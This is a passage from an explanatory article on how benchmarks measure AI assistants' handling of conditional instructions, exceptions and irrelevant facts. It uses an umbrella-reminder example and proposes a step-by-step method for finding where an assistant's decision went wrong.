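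The best model, QwQ-32B, satisfied every constraint in 27.2% of cases. All 15 models followed conditional constraints less often than plain ones, by 13 to 24 percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, followed 58.0% of the plain constraints and 35.1% of the conditional ones. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest score on conditional constraints, at 41.5%.

A model can fail a conditional constraint because it doesn't recognize that the condition is true, or because it can't do what the constraint requires. To separate these causes, Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that each of four models had failed, deleted the "if" part so that the constraints always applied, and ran the cases again. If the model now succeeded, they attributed the original failure to the condition. This accounted for more than 30% of the failures.

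The test has a large gap because Qi and colleagues leave a constraint out of the score when its condition is false. In the umbrella example, this would mean grading the assistant only on rainy days. A model that ignored every "if" and always followed the conditional constraints would lose no points for applying them where they don't belong.

AGENTIF's scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the AgentIF Team's leaderboard lists the same 15 models as the original paper, none of which is close to the current frontier. Newer tests suggest that following several instructions at once is still hard. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models conversations of four to ten turns with one to three format requirements. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every requirement in 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%. With three requirements, most models' success rates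 were only about a third of their rates with one.

Models in that test broke requirements from early in the conversation no more often than recent ones, and longer conversations weren't detectably harder, so memory wasn't the problem. An assistant may therefore remember all of a user's many standing instructions and still fail to satisfy them together. But Xu and colleagues don't score conditional requirements separately, so we can't tell from this result whether models have become better at handling them.

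Two other tests come closer to everyday conditions. *TOD-ProcBench* (2025) uses nested if-then procedures from customer service, in which the assistant must verify facts such as a customer's membership level or the purchase date before it acts. In an example from *TriggerBench*, a user has a cello in the car trunk and much later writes "I've arrived." The assistant should then remind them about the cello without being asked.

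*TriggerBench* also tests whether the assistant stays silent when it should, which AGENTIF doesn't. According to *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026), it includes versions in which the matter has already been resolved, so the assistant should say nothing. The same paper reports 51.62% accuracy for a standard method that searches the conversation for relevant passages. The search often fails to connect a message such as "I've arrived" with a remark about a cello because the two have little in common.

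### Irrelevant facts and exceptions

The first two rows of the umbrella table have a close counterpart in research on beliefs. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave models default rules about made-up things with names like "Kitylu", so the models couldn't rely on what they knew about the world. They then revealed facts one at a time, some irrelevant, some supporting the current conclusion and some overturning it. After each fact, the model had to say whether the conclusion still held.

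In one part of the test, irrelevant facts led GPT-5.1 to change its answer wrongly less than 1% of the time, compared with 36% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. But when a new fact undermined a conclusion that GPT-5.1 had just drawn from default rules, it revised its answer correctly only 3.5% of the time. An assistant with this weakness would correctly ignore the parcel but still recommend the umbrella after the user had mentioned the car, so a test that used only the parcel would miss the problem.

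Several models correctly labeled a fact as counting against their conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. GPT-5-mini labeled such facts correctly 95.4% of the time but changed its answer in only 20.3% of cases. Qwen3-32B was the only model tested both with and without extended reasoning. Without it, the model was 67 percentage points less accurate on facts that undermined its conclusion than on facts that supported it. Extended reasoning reduced that gap to about one point.

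These results are about beliefs, and wishes may behave differently. However, *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to expect similar trouble. It tested 28 models on 20 problems and found that some did very well, but that models struggled to tell rules with exceptions from rules without them. An assistant that treats "an umbrella if it's raining" as a rule without exceptions will not make the exception for driving.

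### Whose answer counts as right

Most of these benchmarks don't involve a real user. In ATRBench, simulated users answer every matching question, and in *ComplexIF*, a language model plays the user. In AgentAbstain, each task ends when the agent asks its question, so the benchmark can show that an agent asked when it should have, but not whether the question was useful or whether the agent would have handled the reply correctly. Its environments also change only when the agent changes them, so no message about the car arrives halfway through a task.

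The benchmarks' authors also decide what users want. Three of AgentAbstain's authors checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them as well designed, and three outsiders gave similar ratings to another 40. These ratings show that the answers match common expectations, but not that they suit a particular person. Someone who campaigns for open salaries may want their own posted on Slack and find the assistant's question tiresome. Liu and colleagues describe their scenarios as conventions for a reasonable default agent, and suggest that later tests could use each user's own preferences about when to ask. They also have no results for people on the same tasks, so we don't know how far 59.5% falls below a careful human assistant's score.

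When Xu and colleagues had different language models judge the same responses, the scores moved by 5 to 9 points, although the ranking of the models being tested barely changed. Testers should therefore use a program where they can, for example to check whether the assistant sent a reminder, and use a language model only for questions a program can't settle, such as whether the wording made the uncertainty clear.

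Testing an assistant only once on each task can make it look more reliable than it is. Liu and colleagues ran each task once, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. When they repeated the test for two models, the average hardly moved, but the results of individual tasks, which matter more to a user, changed from run to run. *BizAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, found that GPT-6 Sol succeeded in 61.3% of single runs but scored only 40.0% when it had to succeed across three runs. The lower score is the better guide for an assistant with a standing instruction, because the assistant has to get the same decision right every morning.

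### Finding the step that went wrong

Suppose the assistant sends the umbrella reminder although the user is driving. It may have misread the user's sentence, missed the message about the car, or understood both and sent the reminder anyway. Most benchmarks would record the same failure in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Misreading the sentence calls for a clarifying question when the user states the wish, while missing the message calls for a better check of the facts.

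The test that removes the "if" suggests a way to find out. The tester repeats the failed case and does a little more of the assistant's work each time:

1. State the wish in full: "The user doesn't want an umbrella when driving, even if it's raining." If the assistant now gets it right, it had probably misread the original sentence.
2. State the fact as well: "The user is driving today." If this fixes the problem, the assistant had probably failed to establish the condition.
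3. State the conclusion: "The user doesn't want an umbrella today." If only this works, the assistant had the wish and the fact but didn't combine them.

If the assistant still sends the reminder after the third step, the fault lies in how it carries out its decisions. For example, an old scheduled task may be sending the message.

Asking the assistant in the middle of the task whether the car makes a difference can change the behavior that the tester wants to measure, so questions about its understanding belong in a separate run. Sadhu and colleagues asked models whether each new fact strengthened or weakened a conclusion, and whether the conclusion still held. Gemma-4-31B recognized 97.0% of the facts that weakened its conclusion when the question about the fact's effect came second, but only 26.4% when that question came first.

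The added sentences also need a control, since any extra text can change a language model's response. The tester can run the failed case again with an equally long sentence about something irrelevant, such as the parcel. If that fixes the problem as often as the sentence about driving does, the assistant is inconsistent, and the tester hasn't yet found the cause.
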